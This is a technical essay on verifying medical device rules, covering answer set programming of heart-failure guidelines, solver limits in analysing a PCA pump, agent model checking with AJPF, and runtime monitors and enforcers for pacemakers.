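In *A Physician Advisory System for Chronic Heart Failure Management*, Chen, Marple and colleagues (2016) translated the American guideline for chronic heart failure, which has nearly 80 pages and some sixty rules, into answer set programming. The program advises physicians and controls no device, although it can recommend an ICD as a treatment. The first version took about two months, so a small team can write rules on this scale. The team found seven recurring patterns, such as "use the second-line drug if the first is ruled out", and made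 the work easier by reusing them throughout.

Several of the patterns exist because one recommendation affects another. The program recommends beta blockers for certain patients, and a second rule requires a diuretic as well if the patient has retained fluid. If something rules out diuretics for that patient, the program also withdraws the beta blocker recommendation. A different rule warns against routinely combining three particular drugs, a problem that a reviewer could miss by comparing the drugs two at a time.

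Small errors are also hard to spot in a program of this kind. In the published listing, the rule for ACE inhibitors (a common heart-failure drug) checks that a condition called `skip_concomitant_choice` does not hold, but the rule that should define this condition uses the name `skip_concomitant_treatment`. This may be only a misprint, but in a running program the closed-world assumption would make the undefined condition always false, so the check would always pass. Some solvers warn about undefined names, but the logic itself allows them. The error would do little harm here, because a third rule adds the missing diuretic anyway.

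Chen and colleagues tested the program in-house and found that its output agreed with their own reading of the guideline. They left a clinical trial, a proof of correctness and patients with several diseases to future work. Covering patients with several diseases is a problem of scale, because a second guideline of the same size would bring the total to 120 rules and add 3,600 pairs with one rule from each guideline. The two expert committees may never have considered the rules in these pairs together.

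Finding such interactions early is worth a lot of computing time. *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Vašíček, 2025) cites an industry study of large systems, which found that about 70% of errors are introduced in the requirements. Engineers discover more than half of those only when they test the assembled system, when a repair costs around 16 times as much.

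### Replacing variables with values

Most answer set solvers cannot work directly with rules that contain variables, so they first replace the variables with every possible value, a step called grounding. They then search for solutions to the resulting variable-free rules.

Consider a rule about two different seconds of one day, the earlier first, such as "a bolus at the first second forbids a bolus at the second one if they are too close together". A day has 86,400 seconds, so this single rule has

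86,400 × 86,399 / 2 = 3,732,436,800

instances, or about 3.7 billion. A rule about three moments has more than 100 trillion. Event calculus needs such rules, because "nothing has stopped it since" refers to a start, a possible stop and the present. Pacemaker timing also needs milliseconds rather than seconds, which multiplies the count for two moments by a million.

*Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) gives the general bound for this naive method. The size of the grounded program grows at most in proportion to

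(size of the program) × *d*^*v*,

where *d* is the number of possible values and *v* is the largest number of variables in any one rule. The exponent does most of the damage.

Practical grounders generate fewer unnecessary instances. If boluses must be at least ten minutes apart, a grounder can discard pairs of seconds more than ten minutes apart, which leaves about 52 million pairs. It can discard fewer pairs for the general axioms of event calculus, because a condition that starts in the morning may last all day.

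Researchers have several other ways around the bottleneck. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (2026) compares systems that ground rules only as the search needs them, systems that compile some rules into the solver instead of grounding them, and a system that rewrites rules so that their parts can be grounded separately. Rewriting helps with long, dense rules, but ordinary grounding works better for short ones. In *Diminution*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ground the program over a selected subset of the values. On five benchmarks, this cut the grounding time by up to 70% on average and the size of the grounded files by up to 85%. A cut of 85% would still leave 560 million of the 3.7 billion instances above. A safety analyst would also need to know that no hazard depended on the values left out.

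### Solver times for the PCA pump

Vašíček and colleagues met this bottleneck when they analysed the PCA pump, the bedside machine whose requirements allowed an overdose. They first tried Clingo, a widely used solver that relies on grounding. Their preliminary models ran only when every quantity had a very restricted range and time was divided into a few large steps. Even these runs took close to an hour, and finer models exhausted the computer's 64 GB of memory.

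They then tried s(CASP), a solver that avoids grounding. It works backwards from a question and represents a variable by a constraint, such as "a time later than minute 295", instead of listing its values. It handled the same scenarios in about 5 minutes with at most 50 MB of memory. The comparison was informal, and Vašíček writes that he has only limited experience with Clingo. An expert might have written a more efficient encoding for it, but the gap to close was very large.

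The running time of s(CASP) grows quickly with the number of events. To establish anything about a given moment, the solver has to reconstruct the history from time zero, and it often proves the same facts repeatedly. A script with one bolus took about 3 seconds to simulate, while scripts with two or three took between 26 and 53 seconds. Vašíček and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. They added a cache of results the solver had already proved, which cut the running time by 66% on average, but the growth remained exponential.

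Asking whether an overdose could occur took longer than simulating a script.

| Scenario | Requirements | Answer | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three patient boluses, long after the start | Original | No overdose | 14.1 |
| Limit reached during a clinician's bolus | Original | No overdose | 20.9 |
| Three patient boluses, soon after the start | Original | Overdose | 15.3 |
| Three patient boluses, soon after the start | Repaired | No overdose | 3.3 |
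| One bolus, with the cap and its period left open | Original | Overdose | 38.0 |
| One bolus, with the cap and its period left open | Repaired | None found | 48.1 |

These times are acceptable for work that engineers do before they build anything, but extending the analysis to more requests is difficult. A patient in pain may press the button dozens of times a day. If each extra request tripled the time (an assumed figure), a 15-minute query with three requests would take about 23 days with ten.

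Adding rules can slow the analysis as much as adding events. When Vašíček and colleagues included the alarms for a low and an empty drug reservoir, one run lengthened from 6.7 minutes to 6.3 hours, although neither alarm went off in that scenario. Together, the two alarms can interrupt every kind of delivery, so the solver had to rule them out each time it calculated how much drug had flowed.

Splitting the question into three runs avoided this problem. The first run determines when the low-reservoir warning occurs, the second uses that time to find when the empty-reservoir alarm occurs, and the third takes both times as given and answers the original question. In one scenario the three runs took 12 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for a single run. The method assumes that each alarm occurs at most once, which is true as long as nobody refills the reservoir during the scenario. This would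 often hold for an implanted pump too, since its refills are far apart.

The difficulty of analysis also influenced the choice between the two repairs for the overdose. Vašíček and colleagues made the bolus check count future baseline flow, partly to avoid interrupting pain relief, but they also note that a rule stopping the flow at the cap would have made the model much harder to solve. It would be bad if designers began to choose safety rules because they are easy to analyse, but a rule that nobody can analyse also has a real disadvantage.

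### Queries that never finish

Some queries to s(CASP) never end, usually because time is continuous. The simplest example is a bank account described in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026). The account starts at 10,000. The customer withdraws 8,000 at time 10 and 1,500 at time 20, which leaves 500. The bank charges a one-time fee of 10 if the balance is below 1,000, so it is easy to see that the account ends up with 490.

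In event calculus, an event's effect holds at every moment after the event, but not at the moment of the event itself. The balance is therefore below 1,000 at every time after 20, and the fee is due at the first such time. But no first such time exists, because there is always another moment between 20 and any later time, such as 20.001.

The solver never finishes searching the gap. To show that the bank charged the fee at one moment, it has to show that the bank had not already charged it, so it considers an earlier moment, then an even earlier one. It ends up considering infinitely many possible charges, although the bank makes only one. Vašíček and colleagues call this behaviour "Zeno-like". In true Zeno behaviour, infinitely many events occur in a finite time, as with an idealised ball whose bounces get shorter and shorter.

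The PCA pump model produced a similar loop. To determine whether a clinician's bolus had reached the maximum dose, the solver needed the total delivered. That total depended on whether the pump had already slowed to its lowest flow, which happens when the maximum dose is reached, so the solver had to check the maximum dose again. The modellers broke the loop by restricting the calculation at that point to the clinician's bolus, because no other delivery could be running. The repair works, but it depends on a person correctly ruling out other deliveries.

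Vašíček and colleagues have since added automatic detection to s(CASP). The solver stops with a warning if the same event keeps recurring in one line of reasoning, each time at a strictly earlier moment within the same limits. The method caught the Zeno-like loops in all their examples. It misses true Zeno behaviour in which the gaps between events shrink but never vanish, such as a bouncing ball's. A warning is much better than an endless run, but it doesn't establish whether the system is safe.

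Getting an answer requires changing the model. One repair adds a tiny delay, so that the bank charges the fee a millionth of a time unit after the withdrawal. The fee now occurs at a definite time, and the query ends. During the delay, the account holds 500 and no fee has been charged, which hardly matters.

The repaired rule also requires a withdrawal exactly one delay earlier, a less obvious change that may matter more. If an account starts with 900 and nobody withdraws anything, the original rule charges a fee but the repaired rule, as written, does not. A low-reservoir alarm repaired in the same way, to sound just after a bolus takes the level below a limit, would stay silent if a nurse started the pump with a nearly empty reservoir.

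Delays can also make a model violate physics. When Vašíček and colleagues gave each bounce of the ball a minimum duration, the ball fell through the floor. They had to make the ball either stop bouncing once the bounces became too short or lose a fixed amount of speed at each bounce. In the bank example, another option is to charge the fee at the same moment as the withdrawal and combine the two effects. This stays closest to the intended behaviour but works only if the effects can be combined.

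### Steps instead of seconds

*Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach meant to avoid both the explosion in values and the endless searches. An answer set solver handles a short list of numbered steps, one for each event, and a constraint solver works out the time and the quantities at each step. If a scenario has five events, the answer set solver grounds the rules over those five steps and a final one, rather than over the 86,400 seconds of the day.

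The constraint solver can also use fractions, which matters for accuracy as well as speed. In one of their examples, an object drops from a height of 21 at time 10 and falls 2 units per unit of time. In a model limited to whole numbers, its height is 1 at time 20 and −1 at time 21, but never exactly zero, so the rule "when the height is zero, it hits the ground" never applies. A pump model with a rule such as "stop when the total equals the cap" could exceed its cap in the same way.

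Vašíček and colleagues encoded more than 30 textbook problems. Larger ranges of values and times had no effect on the hybrid solvers, which needed up to 30 MB of memory in that experiment. Plain Clingo needed up to 50 GB on the problems where it hit the 300-second limit. Increasing the number of events slowed the hybrid solvers, while s(CASP) reached the time limit at only eight events.

| Approach | Finer time and larger values | More events |
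|---|---|---|
| Clingo, with grounding | Steep growth in time and memory | Almost no effect |
| s(CASP), without grounding | Usually little effect | Exponential growth |
| Hybrid | No effect | Clear growth, but much slower than s(CASP) |

Vašíček and colleagues have not yet applied the hybrid method to the PCA pump, but list this as future work. The method handles only quantities that change at a constant rate between events. This suits a pump's flow, but not a drug's concentration in the blood, whose decline slows over time. The modeller also has to write a constraint for each automatic event so that the solver cannot skip the moment that triggers it.

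As with the earlier search for overdoses, finding no failure does not prove that none exists. The solver checks scenarios of one step, then two, and so on up to a maximum that the user sets, so a longer scenario could still go wrong. Such a search is still useful for a pump that gives a few boluses a day. But a heart beating 60 times a minute produces 86,400 events a day, which is too many to list, so engineers need a method for pacemakers that exploits the repetition from beat to beat.

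### What the worst case implies

Computer scientists have classified many of these problems by how the effort grows in the worst case. The table gives the standard results.

| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| What follows from Horn rules, which are if–then rules without "not" or "or" (no variables)? | Time proportional to the size of the rules |
| Does a grounded program with "not" have an answer set? | NP-complete: every known method can take exponential time |
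| Does it have one before grounding, with variables over a finite set of values? | NEXPTIME-complete: exponential time is unavoidable |
| Does a model satisfy a branching-time property, such as "the device can always get back to normal pacing"? | Time proportional to the size of the model times the size of the property |
| Does a model satisfy a linear-time property, such as "a pulse follows every long pause"? | Proportional to the size of the model, exponential in the property |
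| Can a machine with several clocks reach a bad state? | PSPACE-complete: decidable, but every known method can take exponential time |
| Can a hybrid system, which mixes discrete switches with continuous change, reach a bad state? | Undecidable in general |

The third and fourth questions from the bottom are about temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A question is "undecidable" if no program can answer it correctly in a finite time for every system it covers.

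These results describe whole families of problems as they grow, so they do not predict how long it will take to check one pump's requirements. Solvers routinely handle large NP-complete problems that have a convenient structure, and the SMT solver in the dialysis study completed its audits of 64 requirements. Undecidability rules out a general tool that always finishes with the right answer, so a project plan that depends on one is unsound. It does not rule out a tool that answers most practical questions but sometimes stops without an answer or runs forever.

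Favourable results can also mislead. Even if an analysis takes time proportional to the size of the model, each extra two-valued setting doubles the model and therefore the time. At one microsecond per combination, checking 25 such settings takes 34 seconds, and checking 40 takes almost 13 days.

### Running the rules on an implant

An implant has far less to work with than any of these solvers. Manufacturers rarely publish the speed or memory of the processors they use, but the battery sets a rough limit. Suppose that a pacemaker's battery holds 1 ampere-hour at 2.8 volts, a plausible size, and has to last ten years. Then

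2.8 watt-hours / 87,600 hours ≈ 32 microwatts,

and the pulses, the sensing, the radio and the computing all have to share it. A rule engine that drew another 3 microwatts would shorten the ten years to about nine.

Running an analysis tool on the device is therefore not feasible. s(CASP) took 3.17 seconds to run the simplest bolus script on a 2.67 GHz processor, or about 8.5 billion clock cycles. At an assumed one million cycles a second, the same work would take more than two hours, and a pacemaker has to decide within a second. A pump has more time, because a dose can usually wait a minute, but it would still need up to 40 MB of memory. The comparison is somewhat unfair because s(CASP) is a research prototype that reconstructs the whole history for every question, while a device only has to compute its next action.

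Engineers can exploit this difference by compiling the rules into a small state machine, which is a fixed list of states and the events that move the device between them. All the reasoning happens before the device is built. The two-rule pacemaker becomes this:

```
IGNORE:  signal           →  stay in IGNORE
         clock = 250 ms   →  go to LISTEN
LISTEN:  signal           →  restart the clock, go to IGNORE
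         clock = 1,000 ms →  pace, restart the clock, go to IGNORE
```

The machine needs one bit for the state and ten for the clock. Each step takes one or two comparisons, which suits a processor that sleeps most of the time. The compiler also has to resolve any tie the rules leave open, such as when a heartbeat arrives at exactly 1,000 ms.

Compiling the rules can also make the number of states grow exponentially. If the rules depend on ten further yes-or-no conditions, such as "magnet present" or "battery low", a single machine may need 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 states. Engineers can save memory by running several small machines side by side, but the combined system still has as many possible states, and the analysis has to deal with them.

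A state machine also has a fixed amount of memory. The PCA pump's cap applies to the drug delivered over the past four hours, and an exact record of that flow could grow every time the rate changes. A device could instead store 240 one-minute totals in about 480 bytes. If it counted the oldest minute in full until all of it was more than four hours old, it would sometimes refuse a bolus for up to a minute longer than necessary, but it would never undercount the dose. Dropping the oldest minute early would use the same amount of memory but could let the pump exceed the cap.

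Unlike s(CASP), the compiled device cannot produce explanations for its answers, and changing one sentence of the rules means compiling and checking the machine again.

### Smaller rule languages

Another way to limit the computation is to restrict what the rules can express. Plain Horn rules need the least computation, but they can't describe even the example pacemaker, because "pace if there has been no beat" needs a "not". It is enough to allow "not" only when it refers to earlier moments. The device can then work forwards through time and always reach exactly one conclusion. The two pacing rules fit this restriction, but the pair "it is a beat if it is not noise" and "it is noise if it is not a beat" does not, because each rule depends on the other at the same moment. The restriction therefore prevents an engineer from leaving a signal undecided and examining both readings. This is a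 greater loss for the analysis than for the implant, which has to act on one reading anyway.

In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) restrict Jason, a popular system for agents built from beliefs, goals and plans. In each cycle, Jason selects one event, one plan for that event, and one of its current commitments to advance by a single action. It leaves the details of these selections largely to the programmer. Their Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) instead responds to every new event, starts every plan whose conditions are met, and runs the plans in parallel, so it doesn't need to select events or commitments. It also drops the distinction between beliefs and goals.

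The restriction simplifies the mathematics. If an agent may choose between several actions, a checker has to consider each possible choice. Without such choices, chance is the only source of uncertainty, and Izzo and colleagues outline a proof that LISA can be modelled as a Markov chain, a system in which the present state alone determines the probability of each possible next state. An existing tool can then calculate, for instance, the probability that the agent completes its task.

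The simplest version of the proof assumes that sensor events and the results of actions have independent probabilities. An implant would violate this assumption, since a damaged lead that produces noise now will probably produce more a second later. A second version allows dependence, but someone has to supply a Markov chain for the environment, which for an implant includes the patient's body.

The saving is also smaller than it may appear, because the states of the chain are the possible sets of beliefs. With 20 beliefs there are about a million possible states, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Izzo and colleagues base their case for the saving on the agent's structure and give no verification times. Their worked example is a surface vessel exploring two areas with limited fuel in changing weather, so it provides no evidence about medical hardware.

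LISA also drops the function that a Jason programmer can write to choose between conflicting actions. If one event triggers both "give a bolus" and "halt the pump", LISA starts both unless the programmer has given them mutually exclusive conditions. In the proposed implementation, an optimiser outside the logical rules weighs competing behaviours such as following a route and avoiding a collision. An implant built this way would need an equivalent component for its doses or pulses, and analysing only the logical rules would leave that component unchecked.

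Engineers can analyse the requirements in a rich logic on a large computer and put a version written in a more restricted language in the implant. The findings then apply to the implant only if both versions behave in the same way.

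## Checking that the device follows its rules

The argument's fifth premise is that engineers can show that the device obeys its rules. This premise combines four claims, and evidence for one rarely supports the others.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still go wrong in the two-rule pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| The rule program has a stated property, such as never pacing within 250 ms after a beat | A proof, or an exhaustive search of the program's possible runs | The compiled code keeps the millisecond count in 8 bits, so the count restarts at 256 and never reaches 1,000 |
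| The compiled code matches the rule program | A proof about the compiler, or a comparison of its output with the program | The crystal behind the clock runs 5% slow, so 1,000 counts take about 1,053 ms |
| The hardware runs the code correctly | Analysis of the circuits, and tests of each unit for faults, ageing and low voltage | A part fails years after the tests |
| This device obeyed its rules on this occasion | A trustworthy record of its signals and pulses | The device breaks a rule tomorrow |

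All four claims concern verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) distinguishes this from validation, which checks whether the product is right for its purpose. All four claims could be true of a pacemaker whose rules harm its patient.

Engineers have some strong tools for the step from program to code, such as CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. Hardware depends more on testing, because a proof about a chip's design cannot show that a particular chip has no cracked joint. Tests of the assembled product can expose faults at any level. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot in which a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a field test. But the researchers already knew about those bugs, so the result does not show that testers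 would have found them in simulation.

### Searching every run of an agent program

A model checker usually searches a model of the program, written in the checker's own language. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, points out that people usually write at least part of this model by hand, with no guarantee that it matches the agent. Program model checking avoids this problem by running the program itself. For example, Java Pathfinder runs Java programs on a special virtual machine, which can save the program's state at each choice, follow one branch, then return and follow the next.

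*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to agents built from beliefs, goals and plans. GWENDOLEN, a programming language for such agents, has an interpreter written in Java. Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF), an adapted version of Java Pathfinder, runs the interpreter and the agent together and checks a stated property in every run.

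The runs depend on the agent's perceptions, which are statements from the sensors such as "the reservoir is low". The analyst works out from the program which perceptions can arrive, and AJPF explores every combination of them. Five yes-or-no perceptions give 32 combinations at each step, and more than a million billion possible histories over ten steps. AJPF does not have to follow each history separately, because many lead to a state it has already explored. Even so, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the search space is large and that checking a program is typically much slower than checking a model.

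The method assumes very little about the environment. It lets the sensors report anything in any order, including impossible sequences, such as a reservoir that is empty and then full a moment later. An agent that obeys a rule under all these sequences also obeys it under the realistic ones, provided that the list of perceptions is complete. If the agent breaks the rule, the analyst has to judge whether the sequence could really occur. If the analyst thinks it couldn't, they can add an explicit assumption, for instance that the level rises only after a refill. A reviewer can then question that assumption.

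This generality comes at the cost of a weaker conclusion. A safety engineer would like to prove the first of these statements, but the method proves the second:

```
at every moment, nothing bad is happening
at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening
```

One example is a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. A typical property is that if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it will eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them. A robot that wrongly believed the person was free would still satisfy this property.

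Dennis and colleagues reply that nobody can guarantee how the real world will behave. They are mainly concerned with whether the agent ever deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. An examiner might judge a human operator the same way, by the decisions the operator makes with the information available. This defence is fair for a vehicle if engineers have separately checked its sensors and controls. It is less reassuring for an ICD, which can misread the heart rhythm and give a wrong shock, even if that shock would have been right for the rhythm it detected.

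Timing is another obstacle to checking implants. AJPF's property language can express "always", "eventually" and "until", but not durations in milliseconds. An engineer could check that a pacemaker agent paces whenever it perceives that its timer has run out, but would need another method to show that the timer runs out after 1,000 ms.

### An aircraft agent and the rules of the air

Webster and colleagues tried the approach on an uncrewed aircraft. Human pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, so an agent that replaces the pilot should follow them too. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the regulations are about 15,000 words long, and formalizing all of them would be impractical. Some passages are also ambiguous. The team therefore chose a subset, expressed it in temporal logic and used model checking to test the control system against it. They wrote one version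 of the agent in GWENDOLEN and checked it with AJPF.

One of the rules forbids an aircraft to taxi at an aerodrome without permission from air traffic control. An analyst could state it for AJPF in two ways:

```
belief version:  whenever the agent taxis, it believes it has permission
world version:   whenever the agent taxis, it has permission
```

Suppose the agent's program adds a belief when permission arrives but has no line that removes the belief if the controller withdraws permission. AJPF will try the sequence in which permission arrives, the controller withdraws it, and the agent taxis. The belief version holds because the agent still believes it has permission, but the world version fails, and AJPF returns the sequence as a counterexample. To check the world version, however, the analyst has to supply a simulated environment that tracks permission. Even then, the check will miss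 an agent that acts on a call meant for another aircraft unless the simulation includes such calls.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes this type of analysis as necessary but not sufficient for confidence in autonomous aircraft. Pilots have to pass many tests, and knowledge of the Rules of the Air is only one of them. Checking a subset of the rules also provides no evidence about the rest.

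In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design in which such an agent would make a robot's high-level decisions. Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, takes radiation readings and keeps a set distance from the drums. All sensor information goes to a central component, which contains the agent and a program that explains its decisions. If an inspector asked why the rover cannot go to a spot beside a drum, the agent would try the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it. Luckcuck and colleagues left the implementation to future work, so the design is not evidence that the approach works in practice.

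The design helps to separate the claims about compliance. Luckcuck and colleagues say that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, but they add in a footnote that AJPF verifies the source code, while the agent runs as compiled bytecode. Someone still has to show that the two match. An ordinary Java virtual machine needs too much power and memory for a pacemaker, so engineers would have to rewrite the agent in a more compact form, which would probably widen the gap between the code that was verified and the code that runs.

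The central component would also store each decision and the readings behind it. Such a record can help show that a device obeyed its rules on a given day, but it has to contain more than the agent's beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that if the rover turned back because of an obstacle, it could show the operator an image of what it had detected. ICDs similarly store the heart's electrical signal around a treated episode, so a cardiologist can judge whether the shock was appropriate.

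### What a finite record can settle

A runtime monitor checks such a record while the device is working. The record is always finite, but the device will keep running, so some rules suit runtime monitoring much better than others.

| Rule | Can a finite record show that the device broke it? | Can a finite record show that it holds for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pace within 250 ms after a beat | Yes, if it contains one early pulse | No, because the next pulse may be early |
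| Will eventually pace | No, because a pulse may still come | Yes, if it contains one pulse |
| Every long pause eventually leads to a pulse | No, because a pulse may still come | No, because another pause may follow |
| Every beat or pulse has another within 1,000 ms | Yes, if it contains a longer gap | No, because a longer gap may follow |

A device that has delivered no pulse for an hour still hasn't broken the rule "will eventually pace", although a patient who depended on the device would have died long before. A deadline fixes this by specifying how long the device can go without pacing before it breaks the rule.

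Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, presents a monitor with four possible verdicts. The verdict is "true" or "false" only if nothing that happens later could change it, and otherwise "currently true" or "currently false". A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". For "never pace within 250 ms after a beat", the best possible verdict is "currently true", which means that the pacemaker has obeyed the rule so far but could still break it.

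Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, in *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification*, propose a monitor that the patient would wear outside the body. They were mainly concerned about hacking, after the FDA had recalled about 465,000 vulnerable pacemakers. The monitor would record the heart's activity through the skin as an electrocardiogram (ECG), compare its timing with limits set by the cardiologist, and sound an alarm if a rule was broken. It would have no wireless link, so an attacker who reprogrammed the pacemaker by radio could not also reprogram the monitor by radio.

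The separate sensor can also reveal failures that the pacemaker's own record would miss. If a pacemaker mistook noise on a lead for heartbeats and stopped pacing, its record would show a series of heartbeats. The ECG would show that the heart was not beating, and the monitor could raise an alarm. But the alarm would not restart the heart, and *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) objects that a warning may come too late.

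The evidence for the wearable monitor is thin. Roop explains that the researchers tested the software on a recording from one 63-year-old man with a pacemaker, feeding it in one heartbeat at a time. Pacing had distorted the signal, so the software could not detect two of the usual waves. The experiment shows that the idea is feasible, but it did not measure how often the alarm would be wrong over months of daily life.

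The monitor's rules also seem to contain a translation error. They use the same "R–P interval" as the maximum time from a ventricular wave to the next atrial wave and as the minimum time between ventricular waves. The original pacemaker rules use two different timers for these limits, and no single value suits both. At 850 ms, the monitor would sound an alarm whenever the heart beat faster than about 71 times a minute, and at 500 ms, it would sound one whenever a resting heart took more than 500 ms after a ventricular wave to produce an atrial wave. Costantini cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime checks successfully.

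Costantini proposes agents that check their own behaviour as they run and take countermeasures when they break a rule. She argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that revise their beliefs or learn. Self-checking needs no extra device, but it may rely on the same sensors, memory and power supply as the decisions it checks.

### Enforcers that halt, insert and edit

An enforcer intervenes instead of only reporting violations. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that an enforcer that watches a program and can only halt it can uphold only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation occurs at a definite moment. This is because it has to decide from what the program has done so far. "Never pace within 250 ms after a beat" is a safety property. The enforcer can't uphold "will eventually pace", because a pulse could always come later and halting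 the program would only make one less likely.

Halting is seldom an acceptable response for a pacemaker. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues trace how later researchers developed more flexible enforcers. Edit automata can suppress individual actions and insert new ones, so they could drop an early pulse or add a missing one, and a pacemaker needs both abilities. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) mentions a guard for industrial machines that can suppress commands but cannot send one when the controller fails to act in time. Such a guard could stop an early pulse but not supply a missing one.

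Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues had earlier developed enforcers that edit a reactive program's signals without delaying them. In *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), they extended these enforcers to rules about time, using the pacemaker as their main example. They generated enforcers for five rules and for one pair of rules, then ran each with a pacemaker program and a simulated heart for 100 seconds of simulated time, in 1 ms steps. The table gives the length of each enforcer's code and the increase in running time.

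| Rule (an "event" is a natural beat or a pulse) | Lines of code | With a complex heart model | With a simple heart model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial and ventricular pulses never coincide | 24 | 0.67% | 6.59% |
| A ventricular event follows each atrial event within a set time | 32 | 1.05% | 9.79% |
| An atrial event follows each ventricular event within a set time | 32 | 1.23% | 10.14% |
| Ventricular events are never too close together | 28 | 1.29% | 7.43% |
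| Ventricular events are never too far apart | 28 | 1.42% | 9.96% |
| Both "follows" rules together | 96 | 4.61% | 25.02% |

The overhead that Pinisetty and colleagues describe as minimal could be large on an implant. Their percentages include the time needed to simulate the heart, which an implant does not have to do, so the absolute times are more informative. A single enforcer added about 0.3 to 0.7 microseconds per step on an 800 MHz processor, or roughly 260 to 590 clock cycles. If an implant ran at one million cycles a second, a plausible speed, the enforcer would take between a quarter and three fifths of every millisecond. The pair of rules needed about 1,000 to 1,900 cycles, which would take up the whole millisecond or more.

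This conversion is rough, because processors differ in how much they do per cycle and nobody had optimized the code for an implant. It still suggests that a real device would need an enforcer that requires less computation, or separate hardware to run it. Enforcing the two rules together also took longer than the two individual times combined, and the experiment did not test all five rules at once.

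The enforcers count time in whole steps, so they can misjudge an interval by up to one step. With 1 ms steps, this error is well within the 5 ms tolerance in the pacemaker specification, provided that every step finishes on time. Using repeated simulation rather than a proof, Pinisetty and colleagues estimated that the longest step takes 0.583 ms without an enforcer, and found almost no change with one.

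### Faults an enforcer cannot correct

An enforcer can change a pulse only before it leaves the device. Formally, each new output must extend the earlier outputs without changing them. The table applies this condition to some pacemaker faults.

| Fault | What the enforcer can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program paces 100 ms after a beat | Drop the pulse | The heart gets no early pulse |
| The program does not pace by the deadline | Add a pulse | The heart gets its pulse on time |
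| The heart beats twice in quick succession | Remove the second beat from the program's input | The heart has still beaten twice |
| The pulses are on time but too weak | Nothing, because its signals do not include voltage | The heart does not contract |

A small change in wording can make a rule impossible to enforce. The enforcer can check "Never pace within 250 ms after a beat" when the program sends a pulse, because the rule refers only to the past. "Never pace within 250 ms before a beat" refers to the future. If the device correctly paces after 1,000 ms of silence and the heart beats on its own 5 ms later, the pulse has broken the rule and can't be taken back. The enforcer could hold each pulse for 250 ms to see whether a beat came, but a patient who depended on the device would then get a pulse every 1,250 ms, or 48 a minute instead of 60.

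An enforcer may also have several ways to satisfy a rule, and some are worse for the patient. If the program sends an atrial and a ventricular pulse at the same time, the enforcer can drop either one or both. The published algorithm chooses at random among the permitted outputs, so it could drop the ventricular pulse even when the patient's ventricles depend on pacing. Pinisetty and colleagues also define a method that changes as few signals as possible, but this only rules out dropping both pulses.

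An enforcer can even overrule a pacemaker that is working properly. Suppose ventricular events must be at least 500 ms apart, and one must follow each atrial event within 150 ms. The ventricles beat at 0 ms and the atria at 300 ms. The second rule requires a ventricular event by 450 ms, but the first forbids one before 500 ms. Pinisetty and colleagues explain in their work on the wearable monitor that a pacemaker should delay its pulse here until the minimum interval has passed. An enforcer with only the 150 ms rule would insert a pulse at 450 ms and make the heart beat too soon. An enforcer with both rules could obey them only by removing the atrial beat from the program's input.

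Priorities between rules would help, and Pinisetty and colleagues list them as possible future work, along with advice from physicians on the pacemaker case.

Newer enforcers, such as those developed in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), can handle quantities that change continuously. Sarwar and colleagues use a model of the physical system to predict when it will break a rule, so their enforcer can also act between two readings. In their example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another. The controller orders acceleration at 1 second, but the gap is too small, so the enforcer delays the command until 1.29 seconds. At 5.22 seconds it inserts a command to hold the speed, at 9 seconds it suppresses another command to accelerate, and at about 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to decelerate.

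A drug pump could use the same method to slow its flow when the total dose reached its cap. But the prediction depends on the model's assumptions. Sarwar and colleagues assume the car in front keeps a constant speed of 50 km/h, so their calculated times would be wrong if it braked.

### Verifying the enforcer

The enforcer is also software, so engineers have to verify it too. A faulty enforcer could do more harm than a faulty monitor because it controls the pulses directly. But its defenders argue that it is much smaller than the program it guards. The pacemaker program has to process the heart's signals, adapt the rate to the patient's activity and save power, while the enforcer deals only with a few life-or-death rules. The generated code in the experiment never exceeded 96 lines. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that their algorithm upholds any safety property that meets their condition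 for enforceability.

*Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* proposes custom enforcement hardware for each patient and uses a model checker to verify it. Using separate hardware avoids running the enforcer on the pacemaker's own processor and makes an exhaustive check more practical.

The reply is persuasive about the rule program, since engineers can analyse a few dozen lines far more thoroughly than a whole pacemaker. Small size supports the other claims less. The line count excludes the code generator, the compiler and the processor, any of which could introduce a fault. A short enforcer can also correctly apply a bad rule, as it would if it inserted the pulse at 450 ms.

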